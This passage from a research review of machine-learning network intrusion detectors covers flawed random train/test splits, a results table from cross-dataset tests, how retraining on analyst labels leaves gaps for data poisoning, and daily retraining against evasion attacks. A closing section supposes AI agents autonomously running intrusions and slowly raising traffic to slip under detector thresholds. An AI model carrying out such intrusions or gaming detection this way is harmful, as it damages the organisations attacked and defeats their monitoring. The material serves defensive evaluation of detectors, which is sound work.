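Researchers commonly shuffle all the flows in a dataset and use 70% for training and 30% for testing. A single attack produces thousands of similar flows, so the test set contains near copies of the training data. Campos compared this with a stricter design that trains on all attack campaigns but one and tests on that one. He also trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. The table shows the best result, by F1, for telling attacks from benign traffic.

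| Training and test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random 70/30 split | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| CIC-IDS2017, whole campaigns held out | 80.1% | 47.4% | 59.6% |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, whole campaigns held out | 98.9% | 91.2% | 94.9% |
| Trained on CIC-IDS2017, tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% | 68.3% | 77.6% |
| Trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, tested on CIC-IDS2017 | 53.8% | 40.1% | 45.9% |

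Near copies explain only part of the fall from 99.7% to 59.6%. The dataset's denial-of-service attacks came from five different tools, so a detector tested on one tool had trained only on the other four. This is closer to Zaro's test with unfamiliar attacks than to simply removing copies. The recovery to 94.9% suggests that faulty records caused much of the fall, although Campos also kept only successful attacks in the corrected data, which may have made them easier to recognise.

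Splitting data randomly into training and test sets makes a detector look harder to evade than it is. Before it is altered, each attack in the test set closely resembles attacks in the training data, where the detector is most confident, so a small change rarely takes it across the decision boundary. For example, the worst-case detection rate of Zaro's convolutional network fell by about ten points when it was tested on later traffic. Zaro also set the thresholds of the three detectors he tested to flag 1% of benign flows, but on later traffic they flagged 1.4 to 1.6%. On a network with a million flows a day, that means 4,000 to 6,000 more false alarms a day than planned.

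In contamination studies the same kind of split can exaggerate the damage, as it probably did for the neighbourhood methods in the water-plant study.

Most of these flaws make detectors and defences look more robust than they are, while the assumptions about what the attacker knows make them look weaker. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, so a white-box attack on a detector tested with a random split gives neither the worst case nor a typical one. The problem predates today's benchmarks. Zaro cites an early argument by Sommer and Paxson about why machine learning struggles to find novel attacks in network traffic, a task that a random split does not test.

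### Who retrains the detector, and on whose labels?

The studies of poisoning assume that operators retrain regularly on recent traffic. It is hard to establish from the research literature how retraining works in commercial products, though vendors may describe it elsewhere. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes one design, a research prototype for detecting web attacks. (A SIEM system collects security logs from across an organisation.) Analysts add labelled events to a store or correct existing labels. Every day the system measures its accuracy on that store, averaged over the classes, and when that average is below 90%, it trains and deploys new models.

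This design catches some failures quickly. If there are five classes and the detector misses one completely, the average can't exceed 80%, so retraining begins. But the check covers only events that somebody has labelled. An attack that the detector passes and nobody notices never enters the store, so the measured accuracy stays high. If an analyst mistakenly marks an attack as harmless, the system counts the same mistake by the detector as correct.

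The analysts may be fairly inexperienced. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports on about fourteen months of fieldwork in a large university's security operations centre, where 10 to 20 student analysts worked with two full-time analysts and two managers. They mainly reviewed alerts, gathered evidence from logs and decided whether an event was benign or needed escalation. People in this role see what a tool has flagged, so they would not come across poisoned traffic that raised no alarm.

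Someone else would therefore have to check the training data. Nkashama and colleagues write that many anomaly detectors are trained without routine data verification, which takes a lot of resources on large datasets. They name three ways for attack data to get into the training set: a campaign that nobody notices during collection, misconfigured equipment and deliberate injection. The malware model in Grosse's 2022 survey is an example of a misconfiguration letting such data in.

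Regular retraining can also protect a detector. elShehaby and Matrawy retrained two neural networks and a support vector machine every day on a random sample of all the data so far, again from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. When an attacker with full knowledge of the current model altered feature values in the test set, all three detectors got much worse. After one retraining, the attacker's knowledge was a day old and the attack no longer had much effect. All three detectors were back above 90% in accuracy and F1, and stayed there after a second retraining.

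That experiment covered three days, so each new day was a large part of the data and could change the model considerably. In a detector that learns from the past year, one day is less than 0.3% of the training window, so the previous day's gradient would probably still be useful to an attacker. elShehaby and Matrawy also tested only evasion, not poisoning. Daily retraining makes an evader's knowledge of the model outdated, but it also gives a poisoner a new opportunity every day, so an operator has to weigh the two effects.

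### When the attacker's labour gets cheaper

The claim that experiments exaggerate the danger rests largely on the resources attacks require, and those requirements are changing. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who pointed out that engineering a tool to produce many different attacks without an obvious common mark takes more resources than calculating an adversarial example. AI systems that write software reduce that engineering work, and AI agents that carry out an intrusion without a human operator also reduce the work of running it. Underhill (2026), in *AI Cyberattacks*, reports that attackers already use AI to speed up intrusions, steal credentials and pick out valuable targets.

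An AI agent sees no more of a detector's verdicts than a human intruder does, and it still has to guess the features and the threshold. It can make more guesses, though, and it can spend weeks raising its traffic a little at a time, which would bore or expose a human operator. But an agent that works quickly may be easier to catch, because it opens many connections in a short time. None of the experiments described so far used an AI agent as the attacker, so they don't show which of these effects is larger.

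Any reduction in the work an attack takes would probably matter most to small organisations. An attacker needs only a few hundred or a few thousand poisoned requests a day at a site with little traffic, as the calculation for the German research institute showed, and such sites have been protected partly because few intruders would spend weeks working on them.
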